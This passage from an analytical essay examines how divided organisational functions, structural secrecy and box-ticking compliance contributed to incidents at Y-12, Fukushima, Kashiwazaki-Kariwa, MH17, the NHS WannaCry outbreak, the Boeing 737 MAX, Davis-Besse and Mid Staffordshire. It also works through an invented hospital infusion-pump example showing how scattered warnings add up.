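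The guards therefore depended on equipment they could not repair. A fixed camera covering the place where the protesters got in had been out of service for about six months. Repairs could wait because Y-12 classed its cameras as "security significant" rather than "critical", though the Pantex weapons plant in Texas classed its own as critical. Another detection feature was broken, and neither security nor maintenance staff knew for how long, because routine tests checked only that the device was sending a signal. Guards told the inspectors that nobody gave them a list of broken equipment at the start of a shift and that they often discovered a fault only when they tried to use the device.

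A programme to install new security equipment caused more trouble between the contractors. The guards' employer raised many concerns and recommended delaying some of the new features. A joint working group considered some of these concerns significant for security. But the project manager, who worked for the other contractor, classed many of them as enhancements for later and could not tell the inspectors exactly how many had been resolved.

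Federal officials oversaw both contractors and received a daily report of degraded equipment. They told the inspectors that under the NNSA's system of contractor self-assessment they could no longer intervene. They believed they could not make the contractor repair a fault if it had identified the problem and arranged a substitute, such as sending a guard to look. Neither the officials nor the contractors worked out whether the faults, taken together, left part of the site exposed.

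The division of contracts can't explain all of this, because guards also made mistakes in their own jobs with equipment that worked. A camera showed the protesters breaking through the barriers, but the guard operating it did not notice them. Another guard silenced an alarm without looking outside. The first guard to reach the protesters let them wander about and take things out of their backpacks. Money mattered too, because the workers who repaired the cameras also had to install the new system without extra staff.

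The hammering is harder to classify. Guards inside the building thought it was maintenance work and said workers often turned up at night without warning. The site's managers replied that both contractors took part in approving such work. The inspectors could not reconcile the two accounts, so either the guards' employer had not told them what it knew or the approval process did not work as the managers believed.

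### Findings and inferences about ownership

PwC and the Inspector General made findings about who was accountable. The NRC and Krebs described particular failures, so readers have to infer who owned the link.

| Incident | Who ran each side | Who had charge of the link | Finding or inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSE | The chief information officer's office ran the national network, and hospitals made many of their own IT decisions | Nobody set security conditions for connecting | PwC found this. That clinical and IT planners relied on each other is an inference from their plans |
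| Davis-Besse | IT staff ran the corporate network, and plant engineers ran the safety display | A consultant used the line, and FirstEnergy probably had no complete record of such lines | The NRC found that IT staff had not told the engineers about their work. The missing record is an inference from the remedy |
| Hatch | Southern Company ran the business computer, and Southern Nuclear held the plant's licence | Staff had found the link but had not closed it | Krebs reports the company's own account. That the link lacked an owner is an inference |
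| Y-12 | One contractor ran the cameras and sensors, and another ran the guards | Federal officials oversaw both but thought they could not order repairs | The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General found this. How much it delayed the guards is uncertain |

None of these investigations tested whether a single owner would have prevented the incident. Y-12 comes closest to a test, because soon after the break-in the NNSA moved the guards' contract under the company that managed the site. The site then spent more than $50 million upgrading its physical security. According to *Y-12 Drops Ball on Security Upgrades*, by the watchdog group POGO, the Inspector General later found that Y-12 still had no comprehensive method for managing and integrating its security and access control systems. Putting guards and cameras under one company had made it clearer who was accountable, but someone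 still had to make them work together.

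## When a warning stays with the function that received it

A hazard with a clear owner can still be missed if the warnings reach someone else. Suppose nurses tell the hospital's clinical safety officer that several infusion pumps have restarted mid-dose. That week, the security chief notices unusual traffic on the server that sends the pumps their dose limits. Together the reports suggest that someone may be tampering with the pumps, but the officer and the chief have ordinary reasons not to compare what they've seen.

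The chief may tell only a few people about a suspected intrusion, so that the intruder doesn't find out and cover their tracks. The nurses' reports describe a device fault and the server's log describes network traffic, so a search for one won't find the other. The records are also in separate databases, and the officer and the chief may lack permission to open each other's. They may also differ in how much evidence they need before acting. The officer might take a pump off a ward on a slight suspicion, but the chief, who is the one who knows about the traffic, sees odd traffic every day and waits for stronger evidence.

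The sociologist Diane Vaughan (2015), in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, calls this kind of failure *structural secrecy*. An organisation's structure and reporting habits can keep people from understanding a situation even when nobody is hiding anything. Her book, first published in 1996, examines the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up shortly after launch in January 1986, killing seven astronauts. The evening before, engineers at the company that made the booster rockets had argued that cold weather could stop the rubber seals from working. The NASA managers who heard them did not tell the officials who gave the launch final approval. PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a summary for people who work on patient safety, describes knowledge scattered among silos that each tend toward secrecy. Much of Vaughan's evidence concerns different levels of one space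 programme, but departments at the same level can also fail to inform each other in this way.

### Three weak signals

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose there is a 1% chance that someone is tampering with the pumps, and the hospital will take them out of use if the chance reaches 20%. There is a third signal besides the restarts and the traffic. The manufacturer has written to tell the regulatory affairs office that one pump's software doesn't match the company's records.

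Each signal is four times as likely to appear when someone is tampering as when nobody is. In either case, the appearance of one signal doesn't change the chance of seeing the others, so each one that appears multiplies the odds of tampering by 4. A 1% chance means odds of 1 to 99, so one signal raises the odds to 4 to 99, a chance of 4 in 103.

| Signals a team knows about | Odds of tampering | Chance of tampering | What the team does |
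|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 99 | 1% | Nothing |
| One | 4 to 99 | About 4% | Nothing |
| Two | 16 to 99 | About 14% | Nothing |
| Three | 64 to 99 | About 39% | Takes the pumps out of use |

An office that sees only its own signal reasonably does nothing. Even two offices that share their signals don't reach 20%. The hospital acts only if somebody has all three signals.

Acting when the chance of an attack is 39% still means a false alarm about six times in ten. A threshold of 20% makes sense if missing a real attack would do four times as much harm as a false alarm, because a 20% chance of the larger harm is then as bad as an 80% chance of the smaller one. If the offices lowered the threshold to 3%, any of them would act without consulting the others, but about 96% of their alarms would be false.

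The result also changes if the signals have a common cause. For example, an unrecorded software update by a technician could explain the restarts, the traffic and the mismatched records. If the three signals always appear together, the second and third add nothing, and the chance stays near 4% however many offices report. If each signal after the first only doubles the odds, all three together bring the chance to about 14%. Staff who multiplied by 4 each time would get 39% and remove the pumps on too little evidence. People who pool warnings therefore need to find out where each one came from. They also need to hear from colleagues who looked for tampering and found no sign of it, because a negative finding lowers the odds.

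### Flight MH17

Fighting between Ukraine's government and Russian-backed separatists began in eastern Ukraine in April 2014 and soon spread to the air. On 14 July a missile hit a Ukrainian military transport plane at more than 20,000 feet, beyond the reach of shoulder-fired weapons. Ukraine closed the airspace below 32,000 feet the same day. Three days later, Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 was crossing the area at 33,000 feet on its way from Amsterdam to Kuala Lumpur. A surface-to-air missile exploded beside its cockpit, killing all 298 people on board.

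The Dutch Safety Board, an independent accident investigator, concluded in its final report in October 2015 that Ukraine had sufficient reason to close all the airspace over the conflict as a precaution. The Board's chairman said at the report's presentation that 61 operators from 32 countries had flown over eastern Ukraine between 14 July and the crash (China Daily, 2015). 160 airliners crossed it on 17 July alone.

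Each group that might have stopped these flights could leave the decision to another. Ukraine controlled the airspace and kept the upper part open. Other governments had intelligence services, but no state or international authority explicitly warned of a risk to civil aviation between April and the crash, according to AIN's *Dutch Safety Board Blames ICAO, States for MH17 Failures* (2015). International law allowed governments to ban their own airlines from foreign airspace or advise them about it, but the Dutch government had no formal responsibility for a Malaysian aircraft, even though the flight had a code-share agreement with the Dutch airline KLM. Airlines generally treated open airspace as safe. Malaysiakini's *On MH17, need for operators to conduct own risk assessment* reports that the Dutch Safety Board rejected that assumption and said operators should make their own assessments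 of the countries they fly over.

Secrecy explains only part of this. Anyone who followed the news knew that missiles had brought down military aircraft. The Dutch Safety Board's *Following up the recommendations in the MH17 report takes time* repeats the Board's finding that no party involved recognised the danger to airliners passing overhead. A Dutch committee that reviewed the country's intelligence services found that they had seen no sign that anyone intended to shoot at civil aircraft. But a missile crew can hit an airliner by mistake, so this was little reassurance. Security analysts were looking for hostile intent and airlines for an airspace closure, and they found neither. Passing more files between them might not have helped unless someone had also asked what a missile that could reach a transport plane could do to an airliner.

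The Board made eleven recommendations. It encouraged countries to share more about conflicts that endanger aviation, and called for greater clarity about when a country should close its airspace. It also wanted ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, to state in its standards that a country with an armed conflict should publish specific information early.

By 2019 information sharing had improved. International standards now covered information about conflict zones, according to NL Times' *Airlines more aware of risks above conflict zones after MH17*. Airlines were analysing uncertain risks more systematically and reacting sooner. But Daily Herald's *Airlines need better info before flying over conflict zones* reports that the Board found very few changes in how countries at war managed their own airspace.

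On 8 January 2020 an Iranian missile hit Ukraine International Airlines flight PS752 shortly after it took off from Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. The Dutch Safety Board's *Safe flight routes* treats the crash as a recurrence of the same problem. Iran had fired missiles at American bases in Iraq that night and its air defences were expecting a response, yet it left its civil airspace open. The US Federal Aviation Administration barred American airlines from that airspace hours before the crash, but the ban did not bind a Ukrainian airline. Iran knew the most about the danger and already had the power to close the airspace, so the airspace did not stay open for lack of information from abroad.

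### An American security order and Fukushima

After the September 2001 attacks, the NRC ordered American nuclear power stations to prepare for an explosion or fire that destroyed a large part of the plant, such as an airliner crash might cause. The requirement was in section B.5.b of a February 2002 security order, and the NRC at first kept its details from the public. Operators had to plan how to keep cooling the reactor and its used fuel with whatever equipment was left or could be brought in. They obtained portable pumps and wrote instructions for running cooling systems and reading instruments without the normal electricity supply.

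The order dealt with terrorism, but a reactor that loses electricity needs cooling whatever the cause. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake brought down the power lines to TEPCO's Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. The tsunami that followed flooded the underground switchboard and emergency diesel generator (Suzuki, 2026). The plant lost the power it needed for cooling, and three reactors melted down.

American officials had already told Japan's nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), about the B.5.b measures. NISA, which sat inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power, did not pass them on to the operators. The Japanese parliament's commission on the accident concluded that it might have been preventable if NISA had passed on the measures and TEPCO had put them in place (NAIIC, 2012). The commission linked NISA's silence to the regulators' negative attitude toward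 new knowledge from abroad. Confidentiality may have made the information harder to share, but by the commission's account NISA also had little interest in using it.

TEPCO probably would not have acted on the information voluntarily. The same commission found that regulators and TEPCO's managers had deliberately postponed decisions on safety measures despite several opportunities, according to Common Dreams' *Fukushima Nuclear Disaster 'Clearly Man-Made', says Parliamentary Panel* (2012). TEPCO had been slow to protect itself against tsunamis, so it might not have hurried to buy pumps in case of a terrorist attack. American operators bought theirs because the NRC ordered them to, so NISA would probably have had to turn the information into a requirement.

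If it had done so and TEPCO had complied, the plant would already have had equipment and trained staff on site. These would have been valuable, because supplies from outside came late and workers could not operate some of what arrived. But B.5.b was meant for a plant with one part destroyed, whereas the tsunami disabled several reactors at once and could have swept away pumps stored near the shore. After the accident, an NRC task force recommended that American operators protect this equipment from natural hazards and obtain enough for several reactors.

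Timing mattered too, because fuel in unit 1 began to melt within hours of the tsunami, while units 2 and 3 kept some cooling for more than a day. If the pumps had survived the water, they would have had a reasonable chance of reducing the damage at units 2 and 3, and a poorer one at unit 1. The commission's claim is plausible for part of the accident, provided that TEPCO had stored the equipment out of the water's reach for reasons unrelated to terrorism.

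### Broken detectors at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa

TEPCO also owns Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, a nuclear power station on the Sea of Japan. On 20 September 2020 an operator there couldn't find his ID card, so he took a colleague's from a locker. According to TEPCO's *Summary of the Improvement Action Report on Unauthorized ID Card Use* (2021), two guards noticed that he did not look like the person on the card, but neither stopped him. He had his own biometric data registered under his colleague's name and walked into the main control room. Some guards later told investigators that it was difficult to speak up because TEPCO employees had complained about guards in the past.

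In January 2021 a contractor accidentally damaged an intrusion detector at TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, and Japan's new regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority, told TEPCO to check the others. The Japan Times (2021) reported that detectors were defective in 15 places and that the regulator judged the substitute measures inadequate in 10 of them. The regulator gave the failure its worst rating for the first time, and in April it effectively barred TEPCO from restarting the plant. TEPCO said it had found no unauthorised entry at the affected places, according to World Nuclear News' *Security lapses impact Kashiwazaki-Kariwa restart*.

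TEPCO's own investigation describes an almost exact case of structural secrecy. Faults in security equipment went into a separate database that only certain staff could open, and reports on them took a different route from reports on nuclear safety. The manager of the plant's security group decided which faults belonged in the database. This separation kept details of broken detectors from potential attackers, but TEPCO concluded that it also made it harder for other departments and the head office to learn how bad the situation had become.

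At a 2014 meeting between the regulator and nuclear operators, a speaker whom TEPCO does not name warned of a major problem sooner or later if the security division was isolated and managers were out of touch with the site. TEPCO's security staff passed the points from these meetings on to other security staff at headquarters and the power stations, but did not report them as important issues to the site superintendent or to senior managers in the nuclear division.

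But other warnings did go beyond the function that received them. The plant told the regulator about each equipment failure at the time and sent monthly reports. When the regulator gave no particular response, security staff took this to mean that their substitute measures were acceptable. Internal auditors noted the slow repairs in 2017 but did not recommend faster ones. The company that maintained the detectors told the head of TEPCO's nuclear division that changes to its contracts could harm quality, but he left the matter to the plant. TEPCO accepts that he could have prevented the failure.

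Money and maintenance also help explain why Kashiwazaki-Kariwa did so much worse than TEPCO's two Fukushima plants, which repaired their detectors promptly. Its detectors were about 15 years old, compared with about 7 and 10 at the Fukushima plants, and it had three local repair engineers, while they had five each. In five years, TEPCO had cut its annual payments for leased security equipment at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa from about 1.34 billion yen to 130 million. TEPCO describes the confidentiality rules as a general feature of security work, so they probably applied at all three plants. If so, they can help explain why senior managers took so long to notice the problem, but not why the detectors broke or why repairs took longer at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa.

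The explanation about isolation comes from TEPCO. According to the regulator's March 2021 notice, as TEPCO quotes it, the company could have avoided the failure by following the rules, repairing equipment quickly and arranging proper substitutes. In response, TEPCO planned to involve staff from other disciplines in reviewing security faults, subject to confidentiality, and to change what information reached senior managers and how often.

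The regulator lifted its ban in December 2023. According to The Straits Times' *Commercial operation begins at TEPCO’s recently rebooted nuclear plant in Japan*, unit 6 restarted on 21 January 2026 and began commercial operation on 16 April. TEPCO had not put a reactor into commercial operation for 14 years.

Since the restart, TEPCO has had trouble with confidential information spreading too widely. In February 2026 the regulator reported that an employee had photographed confidential documents about the plant and emailed a summary to 16 colleagues, according to Jiji Press's *TEPCO Employee Improperly Shared Confidential N-Plant Documents* (2026). In July the regulator announced that both Fukushima plants had kept confidential counter-terrorism documents in shared folders, where staff without clearance could read them, as Xinhua's *日本福岛核电站反恐机密信息管理有漏洞* (2026) reports. The regulator had found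 no leak outside the company in either case.

These incidents encourage a return to stricter secrecy, and TEPCO's plan to prevent leaks includes extra locks on the rooms where it keeps such documents. A site superintendent can still use a report that ten detectors have been broken for more than a month, even if it omits their locations. Senior managers at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa would have learned about the slow repairs from such reports, which would have given little help to a saboteur.

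### The alerts before WannaCry

On 12 May 2017 a program called WannaCry spread across the world, encrypting computers that ran Microsoft Windows and demanding a ransom. It did not specifically target England's National Health Service (NHS), but it disrupted at least 80 of the country's 236 trusts, the organisations that run hospitals and other services. It infected 34 of them. The other 46 were disrupted because they shut down systems as a precaution or depended on an infected neighbouring trust. WannaCry also infected 595 family doctors' practices. These figures come from *Investigation* (2017) by the National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament.

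NHS England counted 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated that 19,494 appointments and operations were cancelled in total. At least 139 patients with possible cancer had an urgent referral cancelled. Five trusts sent some emergency patients elsewhere. NHS organisations reported no cases of harm to patients. The disruption might have lasted longer if a security researcher had not found a way to stop the program on the first evening.

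Microsoft released a patch in March, well before the attack. NHS Digital, which ran the health service's national computer systems, sent trusts alerts on 17 March and 28 April asking them to install it. Most of the infected machines ran a version of Windows that the patch would have protected. But neither the Department of Health nor the national bodies had a formal way to check whether a trust had followed an alert. NHS Digital had inspected 88 trusts that agreed to a visit, and none had passed, but it could not order them to improve.

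NHS Digital had the cybersecurity knowledge but could not require trusts to make changes. NHS Improvement supervised trusts' performance and the Care Quality Commission inspected the quality and safety of their care, and both could require changes. But neither was mainly concerned with computers, and the Commission's inspections of leadership had not focused on cybersecurity.

A similar gap existed inside many trusts. NHS Digital found that trusts had generally not identified cybersecurity as a risk to patients and tended to overestimate how well they could handle an attack. It attributed this to a lack of understanding rather than neglect. An IT department may treat a Windows alert as one of many updates to install when convenient, while a medical director who understood that the same flaw could close an emergency department might ask for it to be fixed that week. The auditors do not trace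 who read the alerts in each trust, so it is unknown how often this happened.

Still, the evidence that acting on the warning would have worked is stronger for WannaCry than for the other cases. The alerts contained a specific instruction to install a patch, and trusts that followed it on their Windows 7 machines protected those machines. But about 5% of NHS equipment, including scanners that only their manufacturers could update, still ran Windows XP, which Microsoft no longer patched. Trusts could have isolated those machines from the network, though staff might then have had to carry results by hand. Better control of internet-facing firewalls would also have kept WannaCry out, even at trusts that had not installed the patch.

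The auditors found no clear relationship between a trust's Care Quality Commission rating for leadership and whether it was infected. Infection was also a poor measure of preparation. Of the 34 infected trusts, 29 were in the north, the Midlands and the east, and NHS England thinks many of them were hit earlier in the day, before the researcher stopped the program.

On the day of the attack, NHS Digital and NHS England introduced the missing check by asking every trust to confirm by midnight that it had installed the patch or, if it was already infected, that it had dealt with the damage and could keep emergency services running. Later, NHS England and NHS Improvement asked trusts' boards to ensure staff had acted on all 39 alerts that NHS Digital had sent between March and May. National officials could now see which trusts had replied, but they still relied on each trust's own account of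 what it had done.

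## When meeting the rules is taken for being safe

On the day of the WannaCry attack, a trust that answered yes to national officials was confirming only that it had installed one patch. If every trust had said yes, an official could easily have taken that as proof that hospitals were secure, although nobody had asked whether they were. A yes-or-no compliance check leaves no room for the doubt that an honest judgement of risk includes.

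Suppose a rule requires the hospital's infusion pump to sound an alarm when it stops delivering a drug. The regulatory affairs office tests the alarm, hears it and records a pass. An engineer suspects that nurses on a noisy ward, who already hear dozens of alarms an hour, will not react in time. The rule doesn't cover how quickly nurses react, so the form has no space for the engineer's concern. Once the file holds 200 passes, the director, who has promised the pumps by April, concludes from it that the pump is safe. The office has accurately reported that the pump met 200 requirements, but nobody has judged whether it is safe.

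Investigators found something similar at Boeing. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. On both flights, a faulty sensor caused software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots could not recover.

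After two 737 MAX crashes, Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the aircraft's certification had followed the rules, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The staff considered the crashes of a compliant aircraft clear evidence that the regulatory system was broken. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, was more cautious. It warned that as aircraft systems become more complex and interact in unforeseen ways, the rules are less likely to cover every situation, so an aircraft can meet all of them and still be unsafe.

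### Boeing employees acting for the regulator

Before airlines can fly a new type of aircraft, the FAA has to find that its design meets the airworthiness rules. American law lets the agency delegate much of this work to the manufacturer. Boeing had a unit of about 1,500 people to do it, some of whom approved their colleagues' evidence on the FAA's behalf.

Most countries' regulators delegate in this way, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review did not object to it in principle, provided that the regulator stays closely involved. But the FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 staff, 24 of them engineers, and only two technical specialists for each Boeing aircraft programme. The FAA at first delegated acceptance of about 40% of the 737 MAX's certification plans, and later delegated more. It also handed over safety documents about MCAS that it had originally kept for itself.

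The 737 MAX was a new version of a plane that was first certified in 1967. For new versions, the rules focus on what the manufacturer has changed and the areas those changes affect. The reviewers found that Boeing and the FAA had followed these rules. Boeing submitted its evidence one change and one regulation at a time. Some of its engineers described their work as meeting individual requirements, and did not necessarily appreciate the safety reasons behind them.

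Boeing also analysed how single and multiple failures would affect the whole aircraft, but it kept this analysis internal, although EASA had already recommended submitting it. Boeing did not give the FAA its safety assessment of the complete aircraft either. The reviewers were told that the authorities had agreed to this, but found no record of an agreement beyond the FAA's acceptance of the certification plan. The FAA therefore received findings about the parts without much of the assessment of the whole aircraft.

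The sensors that gave MCAS false readings are an example of what this arrangement could miss. They measure the angle of attack, which is the angle at which the wing meets the air. Boeing had not changed them from the previous 737, and none of its changes affected how they worked, so the rules did not require anyone to assess them again. But MCAS, which was new to the 737, relied on a reading from one of them. The rules covered only what a change might affect, so the reviewers recommended also assessing what might affect the change.

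### How MCAS grew

Boeing introduced MCAS largely to comply with a rule. The MAX had larger engines in a different position, and in tight turns at high speed it might not have handled as regulations require. MCAS corrected this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail that tilts the nose up or down, without any command from the pilots.

Safety analysts grade each possible failure by its consequences, from minor to catastrophic, and a worse grade requires a lower probability. Boeing classed the loss of MCAS as minor. The safety assessment also dealt with an MCAS failure that it classed as hazardous, for which the chance could be no more than 1 in 10 million. Boeing reached that figure by multiplying two probabilities. One was the chance of the system failing, and the other was a 1-in-1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in the relevant part of its range of speeds and manoeuvres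 at the time. With that second factor, a system that failed once in 10,000 would pass:

1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000,000

The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that the 1-in-1,000 figure came from guidance on choosing flight tests and that using it to meet a safety requirement was not standard practice.

Boeing also counted on pilots to stop MCAS if it activated by mistake. FAA guidance for test flights often allows a pilot one second to notice a fault and three to respond. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, so in four seconds it would move about 1.1 degrees, which Boeing thought a pilot could handle. If the pilot took nine seconds, it would move 2.4 degrees. The reviewers found no study that supported the guidance, which was meant for test pilots who know what fault is coming. In 2012 one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS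 in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic". According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing did not tell the FAA about this, and no rule required it to.

Another assumption was that several mistaken activations would be no worse than one, because the crew would put the stabiliser back each time. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times.

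During flight tests, Boeing found that the aircraft also behaved unacceptably at low speed near a stall, the point at which the wings lose lift. In March 2016 two senior managers approved a redesign that let MCAS move the stabiliser further at low speed. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The committee's staff could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps. By then, the people making different decisions about MCAS had different information about it.

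| Who | What they had to decide | What they lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's safety analysts | Whether the safety assessment still held after the redesign | A new analysis, because Boeing considered the original high-speed use the critical one |
| The FAA's technical specialists | Whether MCAS was novel enough to need closer scrutiny | Certification documents describing its new role at low speed |
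| The FAA officials who dealt with the manual | Whether pilots needed to know about MCAS | Any knowledge of the redesign |
| Airline pilots | What to do when the nose went down by itself | A description of MCAS in the manual |

Some FAA staff knew about MCAS, but the information reached disconnected groups in fragments. The reviewers believed that if the technical specialists had known the details, they would probably have demanded a formal paper on this new use of the stabiliser. That paper would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface that pilots move by pulling on the control column. This is opinion about something that did not happen, but the reviewers certify aircraft and had spent two weeks going through Boeing's documents.

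Vaughan's concept of structural secrecy explains some of this, since each group worked from different documents and addressed a different question. But people at Boeing also chose to draw less attention to MCAS. Minutes of a June 2013 meeting record a warning that presenting it as a new function could mean more certification work and pilot training. Employees therefore planned to describe it as an addition to an existing system, and one of the FAA's representatives at Boeing agreed.

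### Doubts with nowhere to go

Engineers did question the design. In December 2015 one of the FAA's representatives at Boeing asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In 2016 a representative again raised the effect of faulty sensor data and asked whether pilots could cope with repeated MCAS activations. These problems brought down both aircraft. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that Boeing never properly addressed the 2016 concerns and that the representative did not report them to the FAA.

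Boeing's procedures made it hard for a representative to contact the FAA directly. A representative who had difficulty with a subject first had to try to resolve it inside Boeing's own unit. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, company guidelines allowed direct contact with the FAA only for technical discussion to understand a documented method of showing compliance, and the representative then had to submit a summary of the conversation. It was therefore easier to ask the FAA how to show that a design met a rule than to ask whether one sensor was enough.

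Fear may also have discouraged people from speaking up. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee identified four episodes in which representatives failed to act in the FAA's interest, but said not all of the episodes broke FAA rules or guidance. A representative could comply with the duty to report and still leave out what the regulator most needed to know.

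At Boeing's commercial aircraft business, one vice president was in charge of safety, security and compliance, and also led the unit that worked on the FAA's behalf, so the problem should not be blamed on separate departments. Combining the functions, at least at that level, did not make the checkers independent. The international reviewers could not establish whether Boeing had an independent safety group, and found that the teams designing each system also assessed its safety. They recommended a safety function outside the design organisation, with the authority to influence the design.

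Commercial pressure explains much of the rest. Boeing was racing to compete with Airbus's A320neo and wanted to spare airlines the cost of training pilots in simulators. Managers on the programme kept a countdown clock in their conference room. People under that pressure have good reason to end a discussion once a finding of compliance is signed.

### A safety system that matched the standard

After the crashes, Congress ordered an expert review of how Boeing managed safety. The review panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, considered seven surveys and held over 250 interviews. It reported in February 2024, in the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report*.

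Boeing had by then adopted a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding hazards, controlling them and checking that the controls work. The panel found that the written procedures reflected the international and American frameworks but were complicated and kept changing, and that many employees did not understand their part in them. It also found that staff at all levels knew little about the company's safety measures and struggled to tell one from another. An auditor who compared Boeing's documents with the frameworks would have found that they matched but learned little about whether a mechanic knew how to report a hazard.

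Employees, including some who did delegated work for the FAA, also doubted that Boeing's reporting channels would allow open communication and protect them from retaliation. Boeing had reorganised the management of the delegated unit, which reduced the opportunities for interference. But managers could still retaliate through pay and furlough rankings, so a reporting channel was of limited use to an engineer whose salary depended on the manager being reported.

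The panel did not investigate any particular accident, so its findings are not evidence of what caused one. The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were addressed to Boeing alone, according to the FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024).

### When following the rules would have helped

Defenders of compliance can fairly reply that many safety rules exist because an accident showed what happens without them, and a new engineer who follows one benefits from that experience without repeating it. A fixed rule is also harder to argue away than an estimate of risk when a delivery is late. Even the chairman of the Joint Authorities Technical Review credited the FAA's certification process with a major part in aviation's safety record, which over five years had averaged one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights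 worldwide. Defenders can also point out that in several well-known failures of compliance, somebody broke a rule or withheld information.

One example is a later accident involving another 737 MAX. On 5 January 2024, while the expert panel was still at work, a door plug (a panel that fills the space for an unused exit) came off a 737 MAX 9 in flight, as AviationPros' *FAA Panel Review Indicates Gaps in ‘Boeing’s Safety Journey’* (2024) notes. Nobody died. In June 2025 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, concluded that the four bolts meant to secure the plug had been missing since the aircraft left the factory. Workers had opened the plug so that others could repair rivets, but nobody made the record that Boeing's procedure required, so nothing prompted an inspector to check the bolts.

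The Board blamed Boeing for failing to give its workers the training, guidance and supervision they needed to follow the procedure. It also criticised the FAA's inspections for failing to make Boeing correct repeated breaches of the same kind. It found that Boeing's written instructions for removing parts were not clear, concise or easy enough for workers to follow consistently. Making the required record would probably have prevented the accident, because it would have prompted an inspection. But the accident also shows a weakness in relying on paperwork, because an inspector checking the records would have seen no unfinished work on the door.

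The defenders are partly right about the 737 MAX crashes. Boeing knowingly delivered aircraft without a working alert for disagreement between the two angle-of-attack sensors, although the approved design included one. It also departed from its own design instructions by relying on pilots to deal with MCAS before trying to remove the hazard or design protection against it. The international reviewers questioned whether the aircraft fully met the rules on stalls and on its autopilot, so calling it a "compliant airplane" is too generous. The FAA had also excused Boeing from installing a modern system for alerting crews to faults, common in newly certified types since 1982, after Boeing argued it would be impractical and expensive.

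But the sensor warning would only have alerted the pilots to the disagreement, not stopped MCAS. Applying the rules strictly would also have left the four-second assumption in place, and nobody would have had to reassess the old sensors. Boeing's own design instructions would have helped most, because they directed engineers to look for a safer design, whereas the regulations mostly required evidence about the existing one.

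### The hole in the reactor at Davis-Besse

The defenders' case is stronger for the Davis-Besse nuclear power station in Ohio, where a computer worm later disabled a safety display. In early 2002, workers found that boric acid from the reactor's cooling water had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten a hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin stainless steel lining still held back water at very high pressure. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have rapidly lost cooling water, which its emergency systems would have had to replace.

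The NRC had regarded Davis-Besse as a well-run plant. It rated plants partly by colour-coded performance indicators, and Davis-Besse's were green, the best rating. One indicator tracked leaks of cooling water, but the leak through the nozzle was too small to change it. In autumn 2001, NRC staff worried about cracked nozzles and prepared an order to shut the plant for inspection by the end of the year. FirstEnergy persuaded the regulator to let the plant run until mid-February.

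The green indicators measured the wrong thing, but the plant was also breaking its licence conditions, which allowed no leakage through the wall of the reactor's cooling system. FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary accepted, in a 2006 agreement with federal prosecutors, that the government could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC, and it agreed to pay $28 million. Honest reports about earlier inspections would probably have led the NRC to insist on shutting the plant down sooner. A rule against the leak already existed, and better compliance with it would have helped more than a new rule.

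### Targets at Mid Staffordshire

Between 2005 and 2009, patients at Stafford Hospital in England went without help to eat, drink or reach the toilet, and some lay in soiled bedding. Meanwhile, the Mid Staffordshire NHS trust, which ran the hospital, told the healthcare regulator that it largely met national standards. In February 2008 a second regulator made it a foundation trust, a status that gave more autonomy to trusts considered well run.

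Robert Francis, who chaired the public inquiry into the Mid Staffordshire NHS trust, reported in 2013 that the trust had concentrated on finances, national targets and winning foundation status at the expense of care. He criticised standards, and ways of measuring compliance with them, that did not focus on what happened to patients. Managers could believe the hospital was doing well because the trust was balancing its budget and meeting its targets, even when relatives on the wards could see that patients were receiving poor care.

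Some of the reported success was false. A nurse told the inquiry that senior colleagues in the emergency department had instructed staff to falsify waiting times so that the hospital appeared to meet the national four-hour target. The trust's declarations about standards also went largely unchecked until the regulator investigated its death rates in 2008. Proper inspection would have exposed both problems sooner, so the defenders' reply holds here too. But that reply does not cover the target itself, because even accurate waiting times would not have shown whether patients on the wards had eaten.

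Francis recommended new rules for hospitals, including fundamental standards for care itself, with inspectors to enforce them and criminal prosecution where a breach killed or seriously harmed a patient. He also wanted hospitals to have a legal duty to tell patients when their care had harmed them, and a ban on agreements that stopped staff from speaking about safety.

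## How far the incidents prove the point, and the case for keeping functions apart

The Mid Staffordshire inquiry examined one hospital trust. A manager deciding whether to reorganise needs to know whether divided functions generally make incidents more likely, and no single investigation can establish that. Two British research teams have looked for patterns by comparing disaster investigations from several industries.

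### Two reviews of past disasters

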